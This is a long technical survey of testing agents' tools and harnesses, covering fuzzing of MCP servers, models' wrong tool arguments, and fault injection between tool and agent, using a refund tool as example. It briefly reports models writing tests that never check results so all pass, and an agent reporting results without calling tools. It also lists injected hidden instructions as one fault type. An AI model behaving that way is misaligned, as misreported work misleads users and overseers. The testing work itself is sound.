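A fixed list of rules is easy to run but produces only the tests that somebody thought of. Tigulla and Vieira asked whether language models could write more varied tests. They gave three open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, the interface descriptions of two demonstration shops. TeaStore has six services, all in Java, and the OpenTelemetry Astronomy Shop has 27 in several languages. The seven prompting strategies ranged from supplying only the description to supplying a ready-made table of violations. Of the 42 combinations of model, prompt and shop, 38 gave usable runs, with 663 tests in all.

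Tigulla and Vieira counted a response as a failure only if its status code was 500 or above. They defined a failure mode as a distinct combination of address, parameter and type of change that triggered such a code, and found 9 in TeaStore and 14 in the Astronomy Shop. No single run triggered more than 57% of a shop's failure modes.

Changing the prompt helped more than changing the model. With the table of violations in the prompt, all the models triggered the same failures. But one 32-billion-parameter model covered all 14 failure modes of the Astronomy Shop when the researchers combined three of its prompts. The list of 14 came from what the runs themselves had found, so covering all of it is weaker evidence than covering an independent list would be. The list also omits a failure from one run that sent a cart quantity above the maximum integer value, so the shop has at least 15 failure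 modes.

A prompt that contained the Coimbra group's rules exposed a small but telling misunderstanding. Given the rule to replace a value by null, all three models wrote tests with an empty string, and none left the parameter out of the request. In TeaStore, these are two different failure modes. The models wrote the missing-parameter tests only after the prompt showed them examples of both. (One model also wrote tests under another prompt that called the services but never checked the status code, so every test passed.)

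The prompts with the least direction found failures that the detailed ones missed. Only two of the 18 runs on the Astronomy Shop tried to check out with an empty or invalid cart, and both had received just the interface description. In TeaStore, three of 20 runs found that removing a product from the cart without logging in caused a crash. The parameter in that request was valid, but the session was in the wrong state, which no list of bad values includes. Agnelo's review describes a similar result from a study of the cloud platform Apache VCL. Bad inputs alone triggered few failures there, many simultaneous requests triggered more, and forcing the platform into particular states revealed faults that neither other method could have reached.

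The count for the Astronomy Shop is uncertain for another reason. Ten of its 14 failure modes concern the checkout, which depends on a currency service and a shipping service. In the test installation, both services timed out on every request, valid or not, so a checkout error may have come from the timeouts and not from the bad value in the request. Tigulla and Vieira acknowledge this and point to one checkout test that succeeded as partial evidence that the checkout validates its inputs first. Sending a valid order alongside every faulty one would have been a better check. bBOXRT has a version of this safeguard, since it wouldn't have altered a checkout request that failed in its original form.

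Counting only status codes of 500 and above as failures also misses some failures. Tigulla and Vieira say that this rule lets them detect only Abort failures, and they cite a comparison of seven other testing tools, most of which rely on the same signal. The rule misses some Abort failures too. In Agnelo's tests, the vehicle-tracking service Traccar returned null pointer errors with status 400, and Api2Pdf, which produces PDF files, returned a full stack trace with the same code. Under the rule, both services would have passed those tests.

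### From web services to agents' tools

Many agent tools are thin wrappers over REST services, and a wrapper that forwards its arguments unchecked fails where the service fails. The inputs that cause these failures are mostly ordinary. In Agnelo's data, an empty value caused 2,522 of the failures and null another 2,437. These two inputs lead partly because their rules apply to every type of parameter, and because one service, AppVeyor, accounts for 170 of the 525 affected parameters. They still matter for agents because models make the same mistakes.

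Poor error messages may matter more to an agent than to a conventional program. The most common problem in Agnelo's services was a server error too vague to classify, which occurred in 15 of them. Seven services disclosed internal details such as file paths or code structure. A programmer can look up a vague error in the server's logs, but a model has only the message, and "Server error" gives it no reason to change the parameter that caused the failure. A stack trace may contain a clue, but it also puts text in the model's context that the provider never meant to publish, and the model may repeat some of it to the customer.

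The status code also matters, because a harness may use it to decide whether to retry. Docker's interface returned status 500 for a malformed search filter, although it correctly returned codes in the 400s for many other invalid inputs. A harness that retries every server error would resend the filter and get the same reply. If the harness hid those attempts, the model, which is the only component able to correct the filter, would not receive the error until the retries ran out.

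## Sending malformed arguments to an agent's tools

### From a schema to a test suite

A tester can apply Ballista's method to a tool's schema by writing a pool of values for each parameter and sending combinations of those values to the tool's server. These tests cost little to run because they don't call a language model. Their results are repeatable if every test starts from the same data.

For `refund_order`, the pools might hold nine order numbers, eleven amounts and five currencies. In this example, A-1042 is a paid order for 40 euros, and the shop trades in euros, pounds and dollars.

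| Parameter | Values | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | `"A-1042"` | accept |
| | `"A-9999"`, `"A-1042' OR '1'='1"` | "no such order" |
| | 10,000 letters | "too long" or "no such order", without delay |
| | `"A-1042 "` (space at the end) | treat as A-1042, or "no such order" |
| | `""`, `1042`, `null`, left out | "order_id must be non-empty text" |
| `amount` | `40.00`, `0.01` | accept |
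| | `0`, `-1` | "amount must be above zero" |
| | `12.345` | "at most two decimal places" |
| | `2147483648`, `1e308` | "more than the customer paid" |
| | `"40.00"`, `true`, `null`, left out | "amount must be a number" |
| `currency` | `"EUR"` | accept |
| | `"euro"`, `""`, `null`, left out | "currency must be EUR, GBP or USD" |

The pools include valid values to prevent masking. When the server rejects a call, it should return a tool execution error so that the model can read it, and it should not move any money. The tester has to check the payment records to confirm that no money moved, because a server could report an error after sending the refund.

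Each test also needs a fresh order, because the first valid call may refund the full 40 euros, and the server should then reject any further refund. As in Ballista, a constructor can create the paid order before each call and a destructor can delete it afterwards. All of these steps have to run against a test copy of the shop.

Testing every combination takes 9 × 11 × 5 = 495 calls, which is no burden for one tool. But a tool with eight parameters and seven values for each would need 5.8 million. A common compromise is to require only that every pair of values occurs together in some call. For `refund_order` this takes at least 99 calls, because each of the 11 × 9 pairs of an amount and an order number needs its own call. If the currencies rotate, 99 are enough:

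```text
for i in 0..10                      (amounts)
  for j in 0..8                     (order numbers)
    refund_order(order[j], amount[i], currency[(i + j) mod 5])
```

Each amount is paired with nine order numbers in a row, enough to cover all five currencies, and each order number is paired with eleven amounts.

The smaller suite reintroduces masking. The valid order number and the amount -1 now occur together in only one call, and the currency in that call may be `null`. If the server checks the currency first, the negative amount goes untested. The full set of 495 calls contains 33 with exactly one bad value and two with none. Adding these 35 to the smaller suite gives at most 134 calls and removes most of the masking.

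Malformed calls should go straight to the server, because many client libraries check arguments themselves, and a call that the client blocks doesn't test the server. For this reason, *MCPGuard* (2026), a study of the software development kits for building MCP clients and servers, sent its test messages with a plain HTTP client.

### What tests of real servers have found

In a random sample of MCP servers, none of the tool schemas from the working servers had a fatal error, so a test generator could read them all. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers from the 7,258 in the official registry that run locally as Node.js packages, and started each one once, without repairs or login details. Only 195 completed the opening handshake. Another 150 failed it, 53 needed credentials and two packages were unavailable. The 195 working servers offered 2,766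 tools.

MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Afsar, who sent no arguments to the tools he studied, found that 58.8% of them had no such marks. A program that fuzzes unfamiliar servers therefore often can't determine whether a tool looks up a file or deletes it.

*MCPGuard* did send malformed values, though only three to each of 32 public servers from providers including Google, Microsoft and Adobe. All 32 accepted the two malformed values in the handshake, a website address and the source of an icon. The third was a malformed identifier in a request to read a resource, a type of request that 21 servers supported. Of these, 15 rejected the identifier, five looked it up and reported that they had found nothing, and one accepted it. The servers evidently checked values they had to use more strictly than values they only stored.

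*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 MCP servers on the public internet and found more serious problems, with 68 reportable vulnerabilities. They included SQL injection, which Agnelo had come across by sending a negative number, and a way to reach forbidden files through the cursor that requests the next page of a list. Such a study is hard to repeat because 41.6% of the servers confirmed in one run had disappeared three days later.

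Developers' bug reports show what the failures look like from the inside. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, read 833 confirmed reports from public code repositories. Several fit the CRASH classes well:

- A tool for running code never finished, which blocked the agent's loop (Restart).
- A note-keeping server returned an empty result for addresses written with underscores, although the matching notes existed (Silent).
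- A request for a prompt that did not exist produced "internal error" where the correct answer was "not found" (Hindering).

Of the 55 server developers who answered a survey, 73% had encountered faults in tool execution, a category that includes missing input checks and handlers that expect the wrong type. Under 5% of those invited responded, and those who did may have had more trouble than the rest.

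The project page *fuzz results* describes a run of an open-source MCP fuzzer on a server with 26 tools for controlling the Chrome browser. The server rejected invalid inputs with detailed messages, which the page attributes to a library that checks types automatically. None of these figures is a failure rate in Ballista's sense, so they don't show whether MCP servers are more or less robust than the operating systems of 1998.

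### Constraints that a program can check

The form in which a provider publishes a rule strongly affects what happens when a caller breaks it. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent 219 altered values to live commercial services from 27 vendors. It made three kinds of call for each parameter: one without the parameter, one with a valid value, and one with an altered value, such as a synonym or a different separator. If the altered call returned the same result as the valid one, the server had interpreted the value correctly. If it matched the call without the parameter, the server had silently ignored the value.

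One service searches for people by seniority and company size. Searching for the seniority `vp` returned 28,417 people, but `vice_president` returned none. When the caller wrote the size range as `51-200` instead of the vendor's format, `51,200`, the service returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range. Every call returned status 200. A caller might well question an empty list but could easily take the 160,884 results for a success.

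Li and colleagues then separated rules that a program can check, such as a list of allowed values or a numeric limit, from rules that appeared only in written descriptions. Excluding altered values that servers interpreted correctly, all 111 violations of checkable rules produced an error. Of the 61 violations of rules that appeared only in descriptions, 44 failed silently.

All the calls went through Monid, a company that offers many vendors' services through one interface and checks each request against the published schema. Monid's checker raised 110 of the 111 errors, so the perfect score mostly shows that a checker enforces the rules in the schema. (The authors are affiliated with Monid.) The 44 silent failures are more informative, because those requests passed the check and reached the vendors. Missing constraints are also common elsewhere. In 2,501 public OpenAPI descriptions, only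 15.2% of the parameters had any constraint that Li and colleagues counted as checkable.

A tester can derive less from a schema when a parameter's allowed values appear only in its text description. The generator then has no list to pick a valid value or a slightly invalid one from, so someone has to read the description and write the list of test values by hand.

### Choosing arguments that an agent might send

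Many calls in a typed pool are ones that no model would make. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) ran a well-known random fuzzer on an agent tool for several hours and got no input that resembled real use. In its own method, a fuzzer first finds arguments that make the tool raise an error. A language model then writes a user request that might lead to those arguments, and the tester gives the request to an agent. The failure counts only if the agent makes a call that breaks the tool.

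In one example, a map-search tool fails on any query of 100 characters or more, a limit its description doesn't mention. The fuzzer found a long string of addresses that made the tool fail, and the agent passed that string to the tool when a user asked for places at those addresses.

Milev and colleagues tested the fuzzer on 32 public tools for the LangChain agent framework and 33 tools they wrote themselves. It found 41 distinct errors with 3,297 requests. A language model that wrote requests from the tools' descriptions alone found 38 with 28,824 requests, and one that also saw the source code found 42 with 20,440. The fuzzer therefore found about as many distinct errors with far fewer requests.

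To find wrong answers that raise no error, Milev and colleagues also checked whether requests with the same meaning led to different calls and results. In one case, a user asked for papers on cancer from 2020, and the agent put "2020" among the search words. The tool, which searches the medical database PubMed, returned a paper from 2024 because PubMed requires dates in a special format that the tool's description left out. This check was far less reliable than the search for errors. The researchers inspected the 1,156 requests it flagged and found that 534 were false alarms.

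### The wrong arguments that models send

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, sorted models' argument errors into five groups. In terms of the refund agent, they are:

- missing information: the call has no currency.
- redundant information: the call sets an optional limit that nobody asked for.
- an invented name: the call sends `order_number`, which the tool doesn't have.
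- a specification mismatch: the call sends "forty" as the amount.
- a task deviation: the call is well-formed but has the wrong order or amount.

Xiong and colleagues collected 600 runs for each of four models and repeated them with 15 changes to the tool's description, the user's request or the tool's results. They compared the new arguments with those of the original run. Invented names stayed under 4% in every condition. Specification mismatches stayed below 8%, except when the description gave the wrong type for a parameter, which raised them to 20–24%. Task deviations were by far the most common error. When the researchers removed one piece of information from the user's request, 42–59% of the runs had a wrong value. The models usually filled the gap with a value of their own, but the tests were single-turn, so they couldn't have got an answer by asking the user.

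Part of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Rewriting the names in a tool's results in a different style should not affect the arguments, yet GPT-4o-mini deviated in about 20% of such runs and GPT-3.5-Turbo in 19%. The results include no repeat runs with everything unchanged, so it is unclear how much of the 42–59% comes from the missing information. The models date from 2022 to 2024, and current ones probably make fewer errors of every type.

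More recent tests show that the tool's description still matters a great deal. Li and colleagues gave twelve models ordinary search tasks on live services. One parameter, a person's department, accepts at least 18 values, but its description gives only one example, "executive". In all 88 attempts, the models chose a value that the service didn't recognise. When the researchers listed the accepted values in the schema, the failures fell to 0 of 89. For two parameters whose descriptions named all the values, the models failed in only 9 of 178 attempts even without such a list.

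The description of `currency` in `refund_order` also relies on an example, "Three-letter code, e.g. EUR". This is probably harmless because currency codes are public knowledge. Even without documentation, every model in the study used the correct standard language codes. A parameter for the shop's own refund reasons, described as "e.g. DAMAGED", would be much riskier.

Models also differ in how many optional parameters they fill. When Li and colleagues gave models a tool with about twenty parameters, two models always set one whose value was unavailable to them, such as the marker for the next page of results, while five others never did.

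### How far one wrong argument spreads

A wrong argument does little harm if the agent notices it and calls the tool again. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often agents did this with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping. In each test run, after the model wrote its first tool call, the injector replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value. For example, it changed London to Manchester, swapped one patient's number for another's, or moved a date by 180 days. The agent then received the correct result for the altered call.

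Gurram paired each of these runs with a clean run of the same task by the same model. A program checked the calls and the final answer against the correct values, which it could recompute because the tools were simulations.

| Pairs of runs | Number of pairs | Wrong in the clean run | Wrong with the injected argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 points |
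| Calls in the injected run all passed validation | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% | +44.7 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the first difference runs from 18.4 to 25.5 points. The larger figure covers the pairs in which the tools accepted the agent's calls, but it is not a clean causal estimate, because Gurram selected those pairs by what happened after the injection.

Of the 516 pairs in which the clean run was correct, the run with the injection was wrong in 286. In 157 of these, the agent never repeated the call with the correct argument, though the model had originally written the argument correctly in almost all of them. In another 47 pairs, only the clean run was wrong, so chance also affects the results.

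The injection barely affected two of the models, which the average does not show. GPT-4o-mini's error rate rose by 2.9 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 0.6, while the other five models' rates rose by 25 to 36 points. The two increases were small because these models seldom got as far as running a tool, not because they were more robust. Gemini often reported results without having called a tool. A tester therefore needs to record how many injected arguments the tool received.

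The harness also contributed to the errors because it gave the models the tools' names and descriptions but not the parameter schemas. The models had to guess the parameter names and sent, for example, `duration` instead of `duration_minutes`. When Gurram exposed the schemas in a rerun, GPT-4o-mini's share of correct clean runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Schemas do not help with the injected errors, however, because Manchester and London are both valid values for a city.

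### A pool of valid but wrong values

None of the 25 values in the `refund_order` pools is another customer's order number, since values of that kind depend on the shop's data and on the conversation. For the customer with the broken 40-euro lamp, a second pool might contain these calls:

| Call | What is wrong | What could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 40.01 EUR for A-1042 | more than the customer paid | the server, from the order |
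| 40.00 USD for A-1042 | the customer paid in euros | the server, from the order |
| 40.00 EUR for A-1042 after a full refund | nothing is left to refund | the server, from the payment history |
| 25.00 EUR for A-1043 | the order belongs to somebody else | the server, if it receives the customer's verified identity |
| 40.00 EUR for A-1042 when the customer asked for 15 euros off and wants to keep the lamp | the customer asked for less | only a comparison with the conversation |

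Writing this pool takes more work than listing extreme numbers. The test shop needs at least two customers and several orders in known states, such as paid, partly refunded and fully refunded. Someone has to state the refund rules precisely enough for a program to work out the correct response. The rest of the call has to be correct, or the server may reject it for a different reason. Gurram's substitutions are a useful starting point because they follow simple patterns: another real person, a related product, or the same date in a different month.

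Detecting the error in the table's last call also requires a task in which the tester has written down what the customer wants. Otherwise, even a careful comparison of results can miss it. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, the models had to search for certified pre-owned cars with a tool whose description offered only "used or new". All 23 attempts searched for used cars, and the service returned plausible results. Their method of comparing three calls could not detect the error, because the tool had applied the filter correctly.

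A developer could also check arguments during normal operation by comparing each one with the user's request before the tool runs. Gurram tried such a check on recorded runs, and it separated the injected runs from the clean ones. He treats this only as a direction for further work, because the result was partly due to how he built the injections.

Some of these errors disappear if the model no longer supplies the value. The order already determines the currency, so `refund_order` doesn't need that parameter. The harness can take the customer's identity from the login and send it to the server, which could then reject order A-1043. Li and colleagues also recommend giving agents fewer parameters, though mainly because some models fill in every parameter they see.

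### Error messages and the model's next call

An agent's next step usually depends on the text of an error message, whereas a C program reacts to an error number and any accompanying text is for people. Two refund servers might both reject the currency "euro", one with "Invalid input" and the other with "currency must be EUR, GBP or USD". A Ballista-style test would pass both, but only the second message identifies the argument to change and the values the server accepts.

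A test suite for agents' tools should record the text of every rejection and check whether it names the right parameter, states the violated rule and, where possible, lists the accepted values.

Informative error messages depend on schemas that can be checked. In Li and colleagues' tests, all 113 rejections by Monid's checker named the parameter and listed its legal values, while all 14 rejections by the vendors themselves consisted only of "Invalid input: HTTP 400". They conclude that this is "the difference between repair and guessing", which is plausible, but they did not compare how agents responded to the two kinds of message.

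In 94 runs, the agent ended up with an empty result and no message because the service hadn't recognised a value. The agent tried another value in 11 of these runs and recovered in none of them. One agent tried `information security`, `security` and then `cybersecurity`, and got nothing each time because the accepted value was `it`. Another dropped the filter and received 42.6 million records.

Xiong and colleagues also recommend better error messages, but they did not vary them either. Milev and colleagues came closer by rewriting tool descriptions. When a language model revised a terminal tool's description using failures that ToolFuzz had found, agents completed 30.4% of file-management tasks with the tool, up from 21.5%. Revising the description without those failures gave 25.4%. Wording clearly affects how agents use a tool, but error messages may not have the same effect as descriptions,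 because the model reads a description before a call and an error message after it.

A direct experiment would vary only the error message for the same failure. For `refund_order`, the tester could reject "euro" with a bare "Invalid input", with the name of the parameter, with the list of accepted codes, or with a false "order not found", and repeat each version many times. The test should measure whether the customer gets the right refund, not just whether the next call succeeds. If the model requests too large a refund and receives the error "at most 40.00 EUR can be refunded", it may send exactly 40.00, even though the customer only asked for 15.

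## Injecting faulty responses between tool and agent

### Making a library call fail

Replacing a tool's response with a faulty one tests the agent instead of the tool. Programmers have long tested ordinary software similarly, by making a library function fail and watching how the calling program responds.

In 1995, Miller and colleagues tested how programs behave when memory runs out. They placed a small library, libjig, between the programs and the standard C library. When a program requested memory through the function `malloc()`, libjig either passed the call on or, at a rate the tester could set, returned a null pointer. Of the 53 programs tested, 25 crashed, including `login` and `df`, which shows free disk space. An administrator might well need both on a machine that has run out of memory. `df` checked the result of every `malloc()` call it made directly, but it also called another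 library function that requested memory without checking the result.

Marinescu and Candea (2009), in *LFI*, extended the method to any shared library. Their tool first works out which errors each function can return by analysing the compiled library, because the documentation is often incomplete. On Linux, for example, `close()` can report an input/output error that the BSD manual doesn't list, so a program written for BSD may not check for it. The tester then pairs each fault with a trigger. In outline, two of the paper's examples are:

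```text
5th call to readdir64()  ->  return null and the error "bad file descriptor";
                             do not run the real function
20th call to read()      ->  ask for 10 bytes fewer;
                             run the real function
```

Whether the real function still runs is a separate setting, `calloriginal`, which turns out to be very useful for testing tools that change something.

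Marinescu and Candea injected random faults into Pidgin, an instant messenger, giving each input or output call a 10% chance of failing. Pidgin crashed shortly after they entered the login details. A helper process had written only part of a response to the main process, which then read later data as the length of a network address and requested a huge amount of memory. Their fault injection tool also caused 12 crashes in the MySQL database server, whose test suite already covered 73% of the code.

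In a later article, Marinescu and Candea (2011) reported 12 serious new bugs in five programs. Automatic injection raised the coverage of recovery code, which runs only after an error, from almost zero with ordinary tests to as much as 60%. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) cites research that attributes up to 92% of critical failures to bad exception handling.

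Random injection wastes many tests on calls whose failure does no harm. In *Techniques for Identifying Elusive Corner-Case Bugs in Systems Software*, Banabic (2015) used earlier test results to choose the next faults and found more bugs than with random choices. Choosing faults this way could save more for agents, because every test run requires several language model calls.

A programmer who has the source code can also build the fault into it. With the C library libfiu, adding one line to a function makes it return a chosen value whenever a test turns that fault on.

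### Inside an agent injector

MCP-Injector, the tool that Iannillo and colleagues built for their experiments, sits between an agent and its MCP servers as libjig sat between a program and the C library. The agent connects to it as if it were a server, and it connects to the real servers as a client, so neither side needs any changes. Each tool call passes through four steps:

1. Observe: read the tool's name, the arguments and the context.
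2. Decide: choose a fault operator, or none, from a list of weighted faults, the state of any fault already in progress and a random number generator with a fixed seed.
3. Act: withhold or delay the call, or forward it and alter the response.
4. Record: write the fault to a log.

The table shows six fault operators applied to `refund_order`, whose correct response is "Refunded 40.00 EUR for order A-1042." The altered texts are illustrative.

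| Operator | What the agent receives | Has the customer been paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Minor mistake | "Refunded 40.00 EUR for order A-1942." | yes |
| Incorrect output | "Refunded 73.10 EUR for window A-1042." | yes |
| Invalid output | a number where the schema requires text | yes |
| Explicit error | an error message, such as "access denied" | no |
| Delayed response | the correct text, 30 seconds late | yes |
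| Silent drop | nothing, until a time limit ends the wait | no |

The last column follows from where each operator acts. The injector produces explicit errors and silent drops itself, without contacting the server. It can alter a response only after the server has processed the request.

The two operators that change words can leave a short response intact. "Minor mistake" alters each word with a probability of 8%. If the injector treats the words independently and doesn't force a change, the six-word refund message stays intact with probability 0.92⁶, or 61%. For "incorrect output", which replaces each word with a probability of 35%, the figure is about 8%. Even a changed word may not mislead the agent, as in "Refunded 40.00 EUR fxr order A-1042". A tester should therefore save both the original and the altered response, because a logged fault doesn't prove that the agent received false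 information.

The log should also link each fault to the agent's behaviour. The injector in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) does this by marking the affected step in the trace, the ordered record of model calls and messages.

### How long a fault lasts

A fault in MCP-Injector also has a persistence. Suppose the refund agent serves five customers in a row, calls `refund_order` once for each, and the fault is an explicit error:

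```text
customer        1       2       3       4       5
permanent       error   error   error   error   error
transient       error   paid    paid    paid    paid
intermittent    error   paid    error   error   paid
```

The first customer's error message may be the same in all three rows, but the best response differs. A retry solves the transient fault but not the permanent one, which the agent should report or hand over to a person. If the fault is intermittent, a retry may work, but the same error may return with the next customer.

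Iannillo and colleagues designed the intermittent schedule to switch between a faulty and a correct phase, but the released injector holds a chosen fault for about 4.3 calls on average and fires it on each of those calls with a probability below 10%. A typical episode therefore produces no fault. Of the 1,905 faults that fired in the main experiment, only nine were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about either kind.

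A test's result also depends on which tools the fault affects. In that experiment, the injector chose one fault at the first tool call of a run, and a permanent fault then hit every later call to any tool. A permanent "access denied" error therefore left the agent with no working tools. In the shop, the order lookup would fail too, and the agent would never reach the refund. To test how an agent handles a broken refund service, the tester has to limit the fault to `refund_order`, which the injector allows.

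### What other injectors can produce

Other papers use different sets of faults. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines eight types for simulated tools in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) defines twelve for a workbench that developers can connect to their own MCP servers. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) compares recovery methods on seven types of fault and, in a separate test, on wrong but plausible outputs.

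| Kind of fault | Iannillo and colleagues | Gupta | Mazumder and Lia | Babu and Agrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error message | explicit error | connection reset, soft and hard rate limits | server error, permission denied | unavailable tool |
| Late or missing response | delay, silent drop | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Changed or invalid format | invalid output | schema drift | schema drift | schema drift, malformed output |
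| Incomplete response | none | partial, empty | empty | partial |
| Wrong or old content | minor mistake, incorrect output | stale data | stale data, contradiction, answer to another question | stale context, contradiction, plausible wrong output |
| Attack | none | none | four types, including hidden instructions | none |

Faults with the same name can test different things. In MCP-Injector, a silent drop leaves the harness waiting until its time limit, so the test covers how the harness handles the wait. For a timeout, Gupta's published algorithm immediately returns an error message. This tests how the model reacts to the message, but a harness that waits forever when no response arrives would still pass.

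For faults that a retry can't fix, the same algorithm oddly runs the tool first and then modifies the response. These faults include a "hard rate limit", which stands for a suspended account. If the code follows the algorithm, `refund_order` would pay the customer, and the agent would then receive a response saying that the account was suspended.

IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos* injects faults at a different point, between the harness and the model. It wraps the HTTP client that the harness uses to call the model's API, leaving the agent's source code unchanged. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes it as modifying the responses that come back. The project page lists 65 fault configurations.

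These faults simulate a failing model, not a failing tool. A truncated response might end in the middle of a refund call, after `"amount": 4`, and the harness should reject the call rather than try to complete it. A poorly designed harness may treat an empty response as a sign that the agent has finished. According to the package page of AgentChaos (2026), truncated and empty responses did more damage than faults that looked more severe, because they spread silently. Such tests complement tool faults but can't replace them, because they don't show how the model handles a false tool result, such as a false refund confirmation.

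### Longer tasks meet more faults

Many injectors give every tool call the same chance of a fault. If that probability is *p*, the faults are independent and a task takes *n* calls, then:

$$P(\text{at least one fault}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each call independently has a probability *p* = 0.2 of a fault, a one-call task has a 20% chance of a fault. A six-call task has a 1 − 0.8⁶ ≈ 74% chance of at least one, and averages 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 faults.

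Applying the fault rate to each call makes it hard to compare kinds of task. In Gupta's fault-free runs, scheduling tasks took 2.1 tool calls on average and travel tasks 5.4. At *p* = 0.2, these averages give roughly a 37% chance of at least one fault for scheduling and 70% for travel. An agent for scheduling could therefore score higher than one for travel even if both handled each fault equally well. Babu and Agrawal note the same effect in their benchmark, where the fault rate also applies to each step.

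The same problem arises when agents make different numbers of calls to do the same task. A careful refund agent might look up the order, check the payment, send the refund and check the payment again. Those checks are good practice, but with four calls at *p* = 0.2, the agent meets at least one fault in 59% of runs, compared with 36% for an agent that only looks up the order and sends the refund.

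Independent faults also make retries look very effective. Without retries, all six calls succeed with probability 0.8⁶ = 0.26. If the harness allows two retries per call, a call fails only when all three attempts fail, with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. All six calls then succeed with probability 0.992⁶ = 0.95. The same retries don't help against a permanent fault. A high score in such a test may therefore reflect the independence of the faults more than the agent's skill.

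The formula doesn't fit MCP-Injector, because the injector chooses its fault once per run. Nearly every run with a tool call had at least one fault, but the number varied widely by framework and fault type. The framework that plans a batch of calls in each round averaged 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain and 1.8 for OpenAI's Agents SDK. Runs with permanently incorrect outputs averaged 7.5 faults and runs with permanent errors 4.2, probably because agents kept working with outputs that looked like successes. Among runs with at least one fault, additional faults were not associated with a lower score.

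Fifty-five of the 450 runs in the fault condition received no fault. The agent made no tool call in 29 of them, and an intermittent fault never fired in the other 26. Leaving these runs out introduces a bias, since an agent that doesn't use its tools differs from one that does. A tester can report the result for all runs first, and then the number of faults each agent received.

Another solution is to inject exactly one fault at a named place, such as the first call to `refund_order`. Mazumder and Lia do this, and LFI's triggers work similarly. Every agent that reaches that call receives one fault, however many other calls it makes. The tester still has to count the agents that never reach that call.

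### Seeds, null injection and paired runs

With a fixed seed, the random number generator produces the same sequence of numbers in every run. MCP-Injector's choices are therefore repeatable as long as the agent makes the same calls, but a model often makes different calls from one run to the next. Suppose a simple injector draws one number per call and injects a fault if the number is below 0.2, and the third number is the first one below 0.2. An agent that looks up the order, checks the payment and then sends the refund gets an error on the refund. With the same seed, an agent that skips the payment check sends the refund as its second call and gets no error.

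Tying each random number to a particular call reduces the problem:

```text
u = random number computed from (seed, task, tool name,
                                 how often the agent has called this tool)
inject a fault if u < 0.2
```

Now the first call to `refund_order` gets a fault in both runs or in neither. Raising the threshold from 0.2 to 0.3 also keeps all the old faults and adds new ones, which makes the two levels easier to compare.

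Babu and Agrawal compute a seed for each potential fault from inputs that include the task, the step and the recovery attempt number. They describe their comparison of recovery methods as paired under matched faults, but they also list the method and the fault rate among the seed's inputs. If the code uses all the listed inputs, two methods may encounter different faults at the same step, and only the average fault rates match.

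The injector may affect the agent, for example by slowing down calls or changing the format of responses. A null injection, in which the injector passes everything through unchanged, measures this effect. Iannillo and colleagues ran each combination of task, seed, model and framework without the injector, with a null injection, and with faults. The null injection added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per tool call. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 18 comparisons between scores with the null injection and scores without the injector showed a significant difference. In one combination of model and framework, however, all three scores were slightly lower with the null injection, so a small effect is possible there.

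MCP-Injector also adds a header to altered responses so logging tools can recognise them. The tester should make sure the model never sees this header, because it could reveal that the fault is artificial.

Iannillo and colleagues then subtract the null run's score from the score of the faulted run with the same task and seed, which removes differences in difficulty between tasks. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) uses a similar design for 275 runs of five agent systems, with ten types of fault and a fault-free run on the same input. Each pair still includes the model's random variation, so a single pair is weak evidence. In some of Gurram's pairs, for example, only the run with the wrong argument was correct.

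AgentCheck makes the clean and faulted runs more alike by recording every tool response in the clean run and replaying those responses in the faulted run, with exactly one changed. Any call that isn't in the recording goes to the real tool. A developer can then add a countermeasure, such as an automatic retry, and do a third run with the same fault.

Replay works well for tools that only read data, but it causes trouble with `refund_order` because the clean run actually pays the customer. In the faulted run, the agent might receive "payment provider unavailable" and sensibly check the payment records with a new call, which goes to the real shop. It would find the refund from the clean run and report success, although none should exist in the faulted run. To prevent this, the tester would have to reset the shop between runs and apply the recorded changes up to the fault. Mazumder and Lia warn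 that the clean run makes real calls, and they intend live comparisons for read-only or isolated servers.

### When a refund succeeds but the response is lost

A timeout on `refund_order` can mean two different things. The request may have been lost on the way to the payment provider, or the provider may have paid and the response was lost on the way back. An injector needs a separate procedure for each:

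```text
lost request:     return "timed out"

lost response:    result = refund_order("A-1042", 15.00, "EUR")
                  log the result
                  return "timed out"
```

The agent receives the same text whether the request or the response was lost. It should try again if the request was lost, but doing so after a lost response may pay the customer twice. The agent can only find out which was lost by checking the payment records, and a payment still in progress may not appear there yet.

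The usual agent injectors produce only the first case. MCP-Injector doesn't forward a call that it drops, and its 30-second delay is deliberately shorter than the connection's 60-second limit. Gupta's algorithm returns a timeout without running the tool. An agent does well on these tests if it repeats the refund at once, but doing so after a lost response would cost the shop money. LFI's `calloriginal` setting solved the same problem in 2009. An agent injector could do the same by forwarding the call, waiting for the result and then withholding it. If the tester has the tool's source code, a libfiu-style fault placed after the payment and before the reply has the same effect.

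The tester should also use a partial refund and count the payments afterwards. If the first call refunds the full 40 euros for a lamp, a correct server will reject the second call because nothing is left to refund, and the agent's mistake does no damage. If the first call refunds only 15 euros, a second refund of 15 euros stays within the 40-euro price, and the server may accept it.

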